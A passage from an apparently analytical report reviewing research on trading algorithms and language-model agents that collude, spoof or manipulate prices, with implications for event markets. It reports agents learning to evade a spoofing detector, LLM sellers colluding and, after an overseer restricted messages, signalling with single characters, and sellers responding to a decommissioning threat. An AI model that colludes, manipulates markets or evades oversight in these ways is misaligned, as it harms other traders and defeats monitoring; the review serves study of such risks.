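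The agents' behaviour matches the theory closely but not completely. Dou and colleagues checked that neither agent could gain from a small change of strategy. But they note that the behaviour doesn't meet their theory's stricter standard, which requires every threat to be worth carrying out when the time comes.

In these simulations, "low" uninformed trading means very little compared with the agents' own orders. When the asset is worth one standard deviation more than average, each of two competing agents would order about 167 units. Uninformed orders with a standard deviation of 0.1 are less than a thousandth of that. Price triggers remained the main mechanism up to a standard deviation of about 3, or 2% of an agent's order, and had largely given way by about 20, or 12%. An event market with sizeable casual trading would be well outside the range in which these agents learned to punish.

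### Over-pruning when uninformed trading is high

As uninformed trading increased, the collusion index first fell and then rose. When uninformed trading had a standard deviation of 100, the agents again earned well above the competitive level, but through a different mechanism, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning bias.

Aggressive orders are more exposed to luck. In the example, if uninformed traders buy 1,000 contracts in the same round, the price rises by a further 10 cents. That costs an agent with 667 contracts $66.70 and an agent with 500 contracts $50. If uninformed traders sell 1,000 contracts instead, each agent gains as much as it would have lost.

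Good and bad luck average out, but the agent responds to them differently. In a hypothetical example that ignores future profits, a cautious order always earns $50, while an aggressive order earns $92 half the time and $12 the other half, for an average of $52. The agent starts with the correct estimates and gives each new result a weight of 10%.

- After a good result, the estimate for the aggressive order rises to 0.9 × 52 + 0.1 × 92 = $56. The agent keeps using the order, and later results pull the estimate back down.
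- After a bad result, the estimate falls to 0.9 × 52 + 0.1 × 12 = $48. The cautious order now looks better, so the agent switches. It stops collecting the results that would have corrected the mistake.

If the agent overestimates an order's value, it keeps placing the order and learns from the results, but if it underestimates the value, it stops placing the order and the error persists. With the simulation's learning rate of 0.01, it takes a run of bad results rather than one to cause this, but uninformed trading produces such runs. Random experiments could lead the agent back to the abandoned order, but each experiment is just as exposed to luck, and the agent experiments less and less. As a result, the agent trades as if it disliked risk, although nobody gave it that preference.

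If only one agent were over-cautious, it would lose money to its rival, but when both are, the price moves less and both earn more. Economists call this kind of outcome an experience-based equilibrium. The agents' estimates are accurate for the orders they place but inaccurate for those they have abandoned, and their normal trading does not expose the error. Dou and colleagues prove that such an outcome can exist at any level of uninformed trading.

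The forced-deviation test gave a very different result here. The agent forced to trade more earned a higher profit that round, at its rival's expense. In the next round it returned to its old order, and the rival never reacted. The agents did not respond to unexpected uninformed orders either. Cheating is profitable because it goes unpunished, and the agents fail to cheat only because their Q-tables underestimate its value.

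Part of the high score in this setting may come from the grid of orders. Two traders who picked at random from the 15 orders would score about 0.68 on the profit version of the index, because the grid lies almost entirely between the two benchmarks and joint profit changes little near the cartel order. Agents that learned nothing useful from their noisy results could therefore score that high. Dou and colleagues report profits of about 54 per agent, against a competitive profit of about 49 and a cartel profit of 55, which implies a score somewhere between 0.75 and 0.9. The excess over the random score fits a bias towards small orders. A wider grid, with orders well above the competitive level, would give a cleaner measure of that bias.

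Dou and colleagues also ran a version with very few information-insensitive investors, in which orders moved the price about 100 times further. Profits were 100 times smaller, at 0.54 per agent, and the agents showed no punishment at any level of uninformed trading. The theory also rules out price triggers there, because the market maker concentrates on accurate prices. The simulation is a weak test of that explanation, because with the chosen values the market maker's own estimate of the asset's value gets a weight of only 0.4% in the price formula. An event market in which professional market makers read the order flow closely would be much nearer to Kyle's original model than to this version.

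### Who pays, and what happens to the price

Who loses money to the agents depends on how much uninformed trading there is. In the main version, with two agents, Dou and colleagues report these average profits and losses per round.

| Standard deviation of uninformed orders | Each agent | Information-insensitive investors | Uninformed traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about +54 | −108 | about 0 |
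| 100 | about +54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | about +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

Market makers broke even throughout. The investors in the third column include hedgers and people who buy whatever looks cheap compared with its usual price. They lose money when uninformed trading is light, because they sell to agents that know the asset is worth more. When it is very heavy, they make a small profit by taking the other side of large random orders. In Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, an interview with two of the paper's co-authors, Goldstein suggests that regulators could use the level of uninformed trading to decide which group to protect.

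Collusion caused only part of these losses. An informed trader profits from people who know less even in a fully competitive market. With two agents, the competitive profit would have been about 49 each, and the agents' restraint added roughly five to that.

Dou and colleagues measured the effect on the market in three ways. Price informativeness is how much informed orders vary relative to uninformed orders. Liquidity is how little the market maker's position changes when an uninformed order arrives. Mispricing is the average distance between the price and the asset's true value. The more the agents profited from restraint, the worse all three measures were, whether the restraint came from price triggers or over-pruning.

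For the 50-cent contract worth 70 cents, an index of 0.75 would mean that two bots buy 1,167 contracts in total instead of the 1,333 they would buy if they competed. The price would settle at 61.7 cents instead of 63.3. As a probability forecast, that price would be 8.3 points too low instead of 6.7, and informativeness would fall by about a quarter. Most of the error would exist even if the bots competed, because there are only two informed traders.

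The simulated market has no order book, so these measures leave out the bid-ask spread and the number of contracts on offer at each price, which are the first things a trader on Kalshi or Polymarket notices about the cost of trading.

### More agents, more patience, more alike

Dou and colleagues varied the number of agents from two to nine. The collusion index fell as the number of agents rose when uninformed trading was heavy, but only from four agents on when it was light. Prices became more accurate and the market more liquid relative to what a cartel would have produced.

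Restraint can raise each agent's profit by a larger percentage in a market with many agents than in a market with two, even if the index is lower. Nine competing agents keep only 36% of the cartel profit, so they have proportionally far more to gain from holding back than two agents do. With an index of just 0.2, nine agents would earn about 36% more than if they competed, while two agents with a perfect index of 1 would earn only 12.5% more.

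Patience mattered only where the agents used price triggers. Raising the discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95 increased the index when uninformed trading was light but barely changed it when uninformed trading was heavy. This supports the view that the two mechanisms are different. A threat of future retaliation deters only an agent that values future profits, while an agent that has ruled out aggressive orders avoids them regardless of how much it values those profits. The argument that cooperation unravels from the last round backwards when the closing date is known likewise does not apply to over-pruning.

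When Dou and colleagues added older prices or past order flow to the agents' tables, price triggers worked better and profits rose. They warn that regulators could make things worse by limiting what trading programs can remember, because cruder learners are more prone to over-pruning. In their March 2025 version, agents that gave more weight to recent results earned higher collusive profits when uninformed trading was heavy. A bot that learns while it trades short-lived event contracts would have to learn quickly from a few dozen trades, so it would necessarily have this bias toward recent results.

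In the baseline simulations, all agents ran the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues describe this similarity as helpful but not necessary for coordination. They compare traders who build on the same foundation model to firms that coordinate through a common supplier.

They also argue that no firm would gain from a better algorithm, because its rivals would upgrade in turn until nobody made much profit, so all firms would settle for similarly basic ones. This argument relies on a threat of retaliation between the people who write the programs, so it holds only under the conditions any cartel needs. A few patient firms that can observe each other's results might be deterred, but an anonymous developer with one account on an event exchange has no reason to hold back. Where the existing bots' restraint comes from over-pruning, they wouldn't respond to the new algorithm.

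### Whether this counts as collusion

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the Wharton paper's use of the word "collusion". He counted 322 uses of the word and its variants in 44 pages. He wrote that colluding means having a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, yet the paper's abstract rules out "agreement, communication, or intent".

Dou and colleagues had anticipated the point and defined collusion by behaviour instead of intent. Under their definition, agents collude if they earn more than they would in competition and each could gain in the short term, at the others' expense, by deviating. The title of Brown's article also contains a fair observation, since every informed trader, including Kyle's lone insider, holds back somewhat to avoid moving the price. The competitive benchmark already includes this caution, so Dou and colleagues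 count only restraint beyond it as collusion.

A more serious weakness is that the definition's second condition adds very little. In this market, any two agents that both trade less than the competitive amount could each gain by trading more, and doing so would always hurt the other. The definition therefore covers every case of equal restraint, whether or not a threat sustains it. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that over-pruning may not be collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense. It also fails Harrington's definition, which requires strategies that reward restraint and punish cheating, as price triggers do. As this report uses the term, agents with price triggers collude tacitly, while agents that over-prune earn supracompetitive profits without colluding.

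People who trade against the agents lose money whether the cause is price triggers or over-pruning, so the distinction matters mainly for the remedy. Hiding past prices from the agents would stop price triggers from working but would not affect over-pruning. A single competent newcomer can profit immediately from over-pruning, and its trades move the price closer to the true value. Agents with price triggers would respond to the same newcomer with a price war.

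The law fits neither case well. In slides for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, Goldstein (2026) points out that authorities detect collusion between people by looking for explicit communication or shared intent, and that programs can reach the same outcome without either. He also argues that such simulations are less vulnerable than laboratory experiments to doubts about whether participants behave like real traders, because the program being tested is itself the kind of trader in question. That argument holds for a firm that trades with a Q-learner, but it is much weaker for a language model, which does not learn from a table.

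## Simulations: agents that learn to spoof or move prices

Collusion takes at least two agents, but a single agent can learn to spoof if other traders react to the orders in the book. Agents have learned to do this in simulated markets. In the simplest simulations, researchers make spoofing a single action that the agent can choose. In others, the agent can only buy, bid, sell and cancel, and has to discover which sequence of those actions is profitable.

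### Spoofing as a ready-made move

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) places a trader on a small grid in which each cell stands for a portfolio of two contracts. Prices are rising, so the trader's goal is the corner where it holds the most contracts. An obstacle in one cell represents a contract that is hard to buy because too few people are selling. The trader can buy or sell honestly, buy or sell while spoofing, or do nothing. Spoofing moves the obstacle to another cell. The trader loses one point for most moves and gains one for reaching the corner.

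The researchers calculated the trader's best moves directly from the rules instead of having it learn by trial and error. When spoofing carried the same penalty as honest trading, it was among the best moves in most cells. From the cell next to the obstacle, a spoofer reached the corner in two moves and an honest trader in four. When the penalty for a spoofing move was raised to 4.53 points, to represent a regulator's fine, spoofing was no longer among the best moves in any cell.

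Spoofing remained among the best moves in some cells of the grid even when it had only a 10% chance of shifting the obstacle. This is weak evidence about deterrence, because where nothing is in the way, a spoofing purchase costs the same as an honest one and has the same effect. The grid also favoured manipulation. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues chose it because it let them study manipulation, and they acknowledged that manipulation might not be optimal on a more complex grid.

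### An agent that finds the sequence itself

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, left more for the agent to discover. His simulated stock market has 1,010 other traders. Five hundred of them place random bids and offers around a private valuation. Another 500 buy below their private valuation and sell above it. The remaining ten are fast traders who predict the next price move from the balance of buy and sell orders in the order book, so only they can be fooled by a false order.

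Byrd first wrote a spoofer by hand to check that spoofing worked there. It buys shares, places bids just below the best bid, and keeps moving those bids so that they stay close to the market without trading. When other traders have bid the price up, it sells its shares and cancels the bids. He then replaced this program with a Q-learner that had never seen it. The learner observes a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it owns shares, whether it could sell at a profit, and whether the market has moved since it placed its last bid. It can choose among six actions:

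- buy a fixed quantity immediately
- bid for a fixed quantity slightly below the current price
- sell everything it owns
- cancel all open orders
- refresh its bid, by cancelling it and placing a new one
- do nothing

Each learner's reward was the dollar gain or loss each time it closed a position, minus a small charge for every message it sent to the exchange. It trained for ten simulated days, and Byrd then measured its profit over ten more.

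To judge whether the learner was spoofing, Byrd used a neural network that gives each sequence of 20 consecutive order actions a score between 0 and 1. The network looks only at whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. Byrd's simulations produced about 2.6 million sequences, 3% of them from the handwritten spoofer. He trained the network on 64% of all the sequences, and it misclassified 37 of about 520,000 that it had not seen before.

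A learner that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing made an average of $405 a day, with a detector score of practically zero. The learner with all six actions made far more, and the amount depended on the bid size Byrd allowed.

| Size of each passive bid (shares) | Learner's mean daily profit | Mean daily loss of each slower book reader |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | $23,644 | $118,565 |
| 1,000 | $100,450 | $293,520 |
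| 1,250 | $119,480 | $499,619 |
| 1,500 | $120,997 | $546,697 |
| 2,000 | $96,195 | $614,292 |
| 2,500 | $61,764 | $756,587 |

The learner's mean detector score across all six sizes was 0.755, close to the 0.842 of a fixed spoofing rule built from the same actions. The learner's profit fell once bids exceeded 1,500 shares, although the book readers' losses kept growing. Byrd also saw rare but very large losses, which he attributes to accidental fills of false bids. That fits the earlier payoff condition, in which the expected loss from being filled grows with the size of the false order.

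The spoofer kept only a small part of what its victims lost. Byrd's figures sum to about zero if they are per-trader averages. On that reading, the ten book readers together lost about $5 million a day with 1,500-share bids, and the learner earned 2.4% of that. The random traders gained $7,732 each and the value traders $2,068 each by trading with book readers who were paying too much. Most of that gain must have come from the prices the spoofer distorted. Byrd suggests these traders gained because the book readers could no longer exploit them, but the book readers were already losing money as a group in the market with the restricted learner.

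### What Byrd's market supplied

Together, the six actions give the learner nearly everything it needs to spoof, though none is spoofing on its own. The refresh action does what the handwritten spoofer did to keep its bids near the market, and the learner can tell when to use it from one of the yes-or-no facts. Byrd had also confirmed in advance that a fixed spoofing rule using these actions earned $48,627 a day, while a fixed honest rule earned $517. The learner therefore had to find a profitable sequence that was known to exist, in a small space of possibilities. This may be why ten simulated days were enough, whereas the Q-learners in Dou and colleagues' market needed at least 20 million rounds to settle on a strategy.

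The ten book readers contributed at least as much to the result. They were the only traders in that market that reacted to false bids, and they never learned. Each lost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day and kept trading the same way, when a real firm would have switched its program off. The learner's messages reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while the book readers' took at least 21 microseconds, so the learner could usually cancel a bid before anyone acted on it.

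Byrd's experiment is good evidence that a program trained only to maximise profit will spoof if spoofing is available and much more profitable than the alternatives. The experiment doesn't show how often real markets offer such an opportunity. For an event contract, that depends on how many other traders act on the balance of buy and sell orders in the book, and how quickly they stop once it has misled them.

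### Training against a detector

Byrd then used the detector in the learner's training in two ways. The first changes the reward. When the learner closes a profitable position, its reward is the profit multiplied by one minus the detector's score. A trade that earned $1,000 after a sequence scoring 0.9 counts as $100, so training lowers the value the learner assigns to such sequences.

The second changes how the learner chooses actions. The learner normally picks actions at random, with probabilities that rise steeply with their estimated values. If refreshing a bid had a value of 3 and selling a value of 1, it would refresh 88% of the time. Byrd's method adds each candidate action to the recent history, uses the detector to score the result, and multiplies the action's value by one minus that score. If refreshing scores 0.9 and selling scores 0, the value of refreshing drops to 0.3 and the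 learner picks it only 33% of the time. The method is less suited to actions with negative values, because multiplying a negative value by a number between 0 and 1 makes the action look better.

| Agent | Mean daily profit | Detector score | Mean daily loss of each slower book reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted learner | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Full menu, no detector, 2,500-share bids | $61,764 | 0.755 (mean over all sizes) | $756,587 |
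| Detector changes the reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| Detector changes the choice of action | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the guided learners earned good profits without learning to spoof, and both versions did avoid the rare, very large losses. However, the guided learners earned about 50 times the restricted learner's profit, and each book reader lost almost 50 times as much as it did to the restricted learner. Some of the extra profit may come from honest use of a larger menu, but the honest rule Byrd wrote with the full menu earned only $517. It is hard to see where $20,000 a day came from if the book readers were no longer being misled.

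An agent penalised for a detector's score learns to lower that score, which it may do by trading honestly or by misleading others in a way the detector has never seen. Byrd's experiment treats a high score as spoofing, and he acknowledges that the method can only discourage behaviour the detector recognises. Wang and Wellman, whom he cites, trained a spoofer and a detector against each other, and the spoofer learned to evade detection by making its orders look like market making. A firm that relies on this penalty would need to test the trained agent by a different measure, such as the losses of traders who read the order book.

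### Conditions under which spoofing is the best strategy

Byrd's findings apply to one learner in one simulated market. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas look for conditions that would apply to any learner. They calculate a market maker's best strategy and check whether it includes spoofing. If it does, any algorithm that finds that strategy will spoof.

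Their starting point is how traders react to the balance of the book, which they measure as

balance = (quantity at best bid − quantity at best offer) / (quantity at best bid + quantity at best offer)

They call the book buy-heavy when this is above one-third, sell-heavy when it is below minus one-third, and neutral in between. Using Nasdaq data for six large stocks in April 2023, they estimated how likely an order at the best price was to fill, given the orders ahead of it. For Apple, the chances of a fill within one second were as follows.

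| State of the book | Sell order fills | Buy order fills |
|---|---|---|
| Sell-heavy | 10.5% | 22.0% |
| Neutral | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Buy-heavy | 19.1% | 11.8% |

A market maker who can make the book look buy-heavy can therefore sell sooner.

At each step of the model, the market maker can place a small order on either side, place a large order on either side and withdraw it before the next step, trade immediately at the other side's price, or do nothing. Each filled order earns half the spread. The market maker also incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the number of shares it holds and with its aversion to holding them. A large order shifts the order book's imbalance toward its own side by the next step. The researchers count a large order followed by an order on the other side as spoofing.

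Suppose a market maker owns one Apple share and the book is sell-heavy. An honest sell order has a 10.5% chance of filling each second. If the market maker places a large bid first, it cannot sell in that second, but it has a 19.1% chance of selling in each following second, as long as the book stays buy-heavy. After two seconds, the chance of having sold is 20% with the honest order and 19% with spoofing. After three, it is 28% and 35%. The large bid also has a 22% chance of filling in the first second, which would leave the market maker with two shares to sell.

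The false bid is therefore worthwhile only for a market maker who doesn't mind waiting, or holding an extra share for a while. Cartea and colleagues prove that a market maker with a strong enough dislike of holding shares never spoofs, and that spoofing becomes optimal in more situations as that dislike weakens. A firm that sets the penalty for holding shares in its trading program therefore also affects, perhaps without knowing it, how likely the program is to spoof.

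The paper's main conditions for spoofing concern only how likely orders are to fill. In a buy-heavy book, a sell order must be more likely to fill than a buy order, and in a sell-heavy book the reverse must hold. Each side's chance of a fill must also rise or fall steadily as the balance shifts. When these conditions hold, there is always some level of tolerance for holding shares at which the best strategy includes spoofing. All six stocks met the conditions, whether the market maker acted every five seconds, every second or every half-second. Testing them requires only data on orders and trades, not access to anybody's algorithm, so the same test could be run on event contracts.

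Passing the test shows only that some market maker would benefit from spoofing, not that any actual one has the necessary tolerance. The fill chances come from a market in which most large orders were presumably genuine, and traders might react less to large orders if many were false. The conditions also assume that the algorithm finds the best strategy, which over-pruning can prevent.

The result again depends partly on the actions available to the agents. Orders are withdrawn automatically after every step, which helps a spoofer, and the main model assumes that at most one share of a large order can fill, which limits the loss when other traders hit it. García Arenas (2025) extends the model in his doctoral thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, by allowing more than one share to fill and adding a price trend and orders at several prices. He finds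 that manipulation can still arise in every case. None of these versions includes the risk that sudden news poses to a false bid in an event market.

### False orders that the trader hopes will fill

The calculations also showed that, at some levels of tolerance, the market maker is better off if its large bid fills, a motive that the usual definition of spoofing leaves out. It buys at the bid price and, because its own order has made the book buy-heavy, can quickly resell at the offer price and keep the spread. With decisions every five seconds and the holdings that Cartea and colleagues examined, this was the only reason to place the large bid in Amazon shares. In Cisco shares, a more tolerant market maker was better off if the bid filled, and a less tolerant one was better off if it did not.

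García Arenas uses the word spoofing only for cases in which the market maker prefers the large order not to fill, and treats the rest as a broader kind of manipulation through quotes. A regulator who looks for orders that the trader meant to cancel would miss a program for which either outcome is acceptable, even though its orders mislead other traders in the same way.

### Which markets are easiest to spoof

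Cartea and colleagues find that as the spread widens, spoofing becomes optimal for a larger range of market makers. If the spread were zero, resting orders would earn nothing extra and no learner would spoof. The wide spreads on event contracts would by themselves make these contracts more vulnerable than the six Nasdaq stocks. But wide spreads often go with little trading, and a market maker who rarely gets a fill gains little from improving its chances of one.

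The researchers also relaxed the assumption that a large order always tips the order book. For most of the stocks, their result still holds if the order fails to do so between 20% and 50% of the time. For Cisco and Intel, it holds only if the order fails between 4% and 20% of the time. These two stocks also had the longest queues, with roughly 2,000 to 3,500 shares waiting at each best price, compared with fewer than 120 for Microsoft. Spoofing may therefore be hardest where, unlike in a thin event contract, many orders are waiting at the best price and no single order changes the book for long.

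Human spoofers on the Taiwan Futures Exchange preferred heavy trading and high prices, according to a study by Wang that Cartea and colleagues cite. The Korean spoofers mentioned earlier preferred smaller stocks. Both groups preferred high volatility.

A known closing date undermines collusion, but in this model it does not prevent spoofing. When Cartea and colleagues limited trading to 30 steps, spoofing could still be optimal at every step.

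### Two learners in the same book

Cartea and colleagues also put two market makers with different tolerances into one market and counted how often each spoofed during 50 steps. In Amazon shares, with decisions every second and no shares at the start, the less tolerant one spoofed about 25 times when alone, and the more tolerant one about 15 times. Greater tolerance therefore did not always mean more spoofing, although with four shares at the start the more tolerant market maker spoofed about twice as often as the other.

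When both market makers traded together, each using the strategy that was best for it alone, their spoofing counts rose to 27 and 30. A false bid raises the chance of a fill for everyone trying to sell, so each market maker could benefit from the other's false bids. When they continued learning together with Q-learning, the more tolerant one still spoofed about 29 times and the other about 22.

When both market makers began with four shares and acted every half-second, further learning reduced spoofing. The less tolerant one went from spoofing about 15 times when alone to about once, and the other went from 32 times to 15. They had learned to avoid placing large orders on opposite sides that would cancel each other out.

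The researchers describe this as coordination, but unlike the price triggers in the earlier simulations, it does not depend on a threat. A market maker that leaves the false bid to its rival avoids the risk of a fill and still sells into the misleading book. Several bots with similar holdings in the same event contract could therefore skew the book in the same direction without responding to one another as partners. However, the simulation leaves out competition between the two market makers for the same buyers, which would be severe in a thin market.

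### Profit from real trades

An agent can also mislead others with executed trades. In one common scheme, pump and dump, a trader buys until the price has risen and then sells to those who follow. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) cites an experiment by Mizuta in which a genetic algorithm, which improves strategies by repeated selection and variation, discovered this scheme in an artificial market with trend-following traders. In the paper's own study, the profit comes from how prices respond to the size of an order, so no followers are needed.

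Suppose, as an extreme case, that every order moves the price by one cent, whatever its size, and trades at the new price. Starting from a price of 50 cents, a trader buys 100 contracts in ten orders of ten, paying 51 cents per contract in the first order, 52 in the second, and so on up to 60, for a total of $55.50. It then sells all 100 in a single order at 59 cents and receives $59, making $3.50 without knowing anything about the event. If the price instead moved one cent for every ten contracts, the sale would push it down ten cents and bring in only $50, a loss of $5.50.

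Real price impact lies between these cases. Studies of individual trades generally find that a larger order moves the price further, but by less per share. Large orders also cost more to execute. If the sale in the example lost another 3.5 cents per contract by filling against lower bids, the profit would be gone.

Tsaknaki and colleagues assume a market close to the extreme case, in which an order ten times as large has only about 26% more lasting effect on the price. The trader has 21 steps and must finish with no holdings. They compared a learning agent with a more traditional approach. The agent consists of two neural networks, one that picks the size of each trade and one that estimates how well that choice will turn out. It trained on 500 practice runs without a model of how prices respond to trades. The traditional approach started with the correct formula for price impact, estimated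 its parameters from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, and then calculated the best strategy. As a benchmark, they also calculated a strategy from the true parameters.

This table gives the average final cash, in units of 0.0001, at three levels of volatility. An asterisk marks learner and benchmark results that were distinguishable from zero over 1,000 test runs.

| Method | Low volatility (0.002) | Intermediate (0.003) | High (0.0168) |
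|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, 500 practice runs | 5* | 5* | 11 |
| Fitted model, 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Fitted model, 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| True parameters known | 23* | 25 | 48 |

At intermediate volatility, the learner beat the fitted model even when the model had ten times as much data. The model's estimates were poor, and the calculation treated them as exact. With 500 orders, for example, the model's estimate of the exponent that governs price impact was 0.79, when the true value was 0.1. At low volatility, 5,000 orders gave good enough estimates for the fitted model to earn more than the learner.

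The learner's profits were small but steady. At intermediate volatility, the benchmark strategy earned five times as much on average, but its results varied so widely that, even over 1,000 runs, its average profit could have been due to chance. The learner's advantage therefore came partly from trading cautiously.

At high volatility, no trader made a reliable profit, not even the one that knew the true parameters. Based on the reported averages and variation, that trader would need roughly 14,000 round trips to distinguish its gain from luck. The high-volatility case is also the most realistic. Tsaknaki and colleagues derived its volatility from Microsoft's share price in April 2018 and set the price impact so that its ratio to volatility matched that of real large orders. Their intermediate volatility is less than a fifth as high.

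The design also helped the agent considerably in finding the scheme. Its reward at each step was the price multiplied by the quantity it bought, minus a trading cost, so the reward favoured buying from the start. The rules then forced it to sell everything at the last step. The agent learned to buy for 20 steps and sell at the end, and when the researchers reversed the sign in the reward, it learned to sell first. It still had to learn how much to buy, and its purchases shrank during training. By the researchers' formula, the best plan that buys at a constant rate for 20 steps and then sells everything at once earns about 0.0005 on average, which is what the agent earned at the two lower volatilities.

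No other trader in this market reacts to the agent, and nothing pulls the price back towards the asset's value. In an event market, someone who still believes that the event has a 50% chance would gladly sell Yes contracts at 55 or 60 cents, leaving the manipulator with an expensive position. The scheme is more plausible in an event contract that few informed people watch, but there the manipulator has to find enough buyers for the final sale. In the thin order book described at the beginning, selling 450 contracts would use up every bid.

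## Experiments: prompted language models in simulated markets

Prompted language models don't need to be trained in the market, so researchers can test them in a few hundred periods, whereas Q-learners needed hundreds of thousands. Most of these experiments reuse Calvano and colleagues' pricing market, which has a unit cost of 1, a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92.

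### GPT-4 sellers and two prompts

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices against each other for 300 periods. They collected the data in December 2023 and January 2024, and the model is now several generations old, but later researchers have kept the design.

Each period, each agent received the cost of a unit, a price ceiling, a history of up to 100 periods showing both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous period. It wasn't told the demand formula or that its rival was a program. Nothing in the prompt suggested retaliating or avoiding price wars.

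Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both told the agent to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore different prices. The profit prompt added only that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The undercutting prompt encouraged the agent to experiment with some risky or aggressive prices and reminded it that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more.

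Fish and colleagues ran 21 sessions with each prompt and measured prices and profits over the last 50 periods. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, sellers charged 1.69 on average, and their profits were 55% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The undercutting prompt's reminder that a lower price sells more did not give the agents new information. When agents with the profit prompt were asked whether a lower price sells more, they answered yes 20 times out of 20.

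Fish and colleagues tested whether impatience would lower prices, as theory predicts, by adding a statement to the undercutting prompt that profit now is always better than profit later. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars in their plans 1.7 times as often.

They also tested an auction in which two bidders repeatedly compete for an item worth the same to both, and the highest bidder pays its own bid. Competing bidders would offer the full value. Agents whose prompt mentioned that lower bids save money made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents whose prompt mentioned that higher bids are more likely to win. If the bidders won equally often, the first group's winning bids averaged about 77% of the value. Two bots bidding for the same underpriced event contract are in a similar position.

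### Whether a threat kept prices up

Fish and colleagues looked for signs of punishment in the agents' plans and in their prices. Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

To test whether an agent's notes affected prices, the researchers reset finished sessions to an early period, replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Both replacements erased the agent's other notes, so the erasure cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The experiment is good evidence that these agents act on what they write, but it doesn't show whether their rivals would have punished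 a price cut.

Fish and colleagues measured how prices in one period depended on prices in the period before. With the profit prompt, a seller lowered its price by about 10 cents for each dollar its rival had cut, and about half of its own last price change carried over to the next period. With the undercutting prompt, a seller lowered its price by only about 2 cents for each dollar its rival had cut. They interpret this as a reward-and-punishment scheme that is steeper under the profit prompt.

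The numbers look too small for that. If a rival's price cut were permanent, the response under the profit prompt would reach about 20 cents on the dollar, below the 30 to 45 cents that Tran and Yu calculated for a seller that ignores the future. An average over ordinary price movements could still hide a sharp response to a large cut. Only a forced price cut can settle this, and researchers ran that test on this design in 2026.

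### Newer models and optimised prompts

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment using the profit prompt and GPT-5.2 set to a high level of reasoning. The average price was 1.79. Profits were 43% of the way to the monopoly level, lower than GPT-4's with the same prompt but still clearly above the competitive level.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reran both prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. The profit prompt again produced higher prices than the undercutting prompt, and 76% of its sessions ended above the competitive price. The average price with the undercutting prompt was below the competitive price. The wording of the prompt still affected prices, but the finding that both prompts lead to high prices did not replicate.

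Firms increasingly let software improve their prompts. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, gave two sellers the same general instructions. After each round of simulated markets, another language model read both sellers' complete records and rewrote the instructions. It was told not to turn them into a secret channel between the sellers. The revised instructions recommended keeping stable discounts relative to the other seller and avoiding identical prices.

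After three revisions, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its share of the monopoly profit (p = 0.03). The behaviour carried over to markets with different demand. Total profit did not change significantly, so optimisation mainly made the sellers' profits steadier and more equal. The sellers were not independent, because a single program used both sellers' records to write the instructions for both. This is more like competitors buying their bots from the same vendor than strangers trading on an exchange.

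### Sellers in a double auction

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, built a market closer to an exchange, with buyers as well as sellers. Language models played five sellers, who valued each lot of metal at $80, and five buyers, who valued it at $100. In each of 30 rounds, every agent could post one bid or offer for a single lot, and matched pairs traded at the midpoint of their prices. By default, the sellers could also send each other a message every round.

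In one variation, an overseer program read the messages and, if it found clear collusion, limited all further messages to five characters. In another, sellers received a warning from their chief executive that the company was tracking the average price of their trades and would decommission them if margins were poor.

| Sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with messages | $90.52 | $451 |
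| GPT-4.1 without messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| GPT-4.1 with messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| GPT-4.1 with messages and profit pressure | $96.26 | $378 |
| GPT-4.1 with messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |
| *Buyers from both models:* | | |
| All GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | $603 |
| Three GPT-4.1, two Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $89.37 | $638 |
| All Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 | $536 |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sellers collude more when they can talk. When sellers could talk, a smaller model gave their written reasoning higher scores for signs of coordination, and their asking prices were higher and closer together. The difference in trade prices is less certain because the margins of error overlap. Oversight lowered prices and pressure raised them by clearer margins, and pressure had a larger effect than oversight when both were present. After the overseer restricted their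 messages, some sellers kept signalling with single characters such as a downward arrow.

Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price and anything above it as supracompetitive. But with five buyers and five sellers, any price between $80 and $100 lets everyone who wants to trade do so, and $90 is only the midpoint of that range. A price of $96 may mean that the sellers bargained harder than the buyers, whether or not they coordinated.

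The bargaining wasn't profitable either. If all 150 possible lots had traded at $90, the sellers would have made $1,500. Under pressure they made $378, the profit on about 23 lots at the average price. The chief executive's message rewarded a high price per trade, and the sellers achieved that at the expense of sales. A cartel is supposed to raise its members' joint profit, but Agrawal and colleagues note that sellers who colluded more often earned less.

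### Patience, data and more sellers

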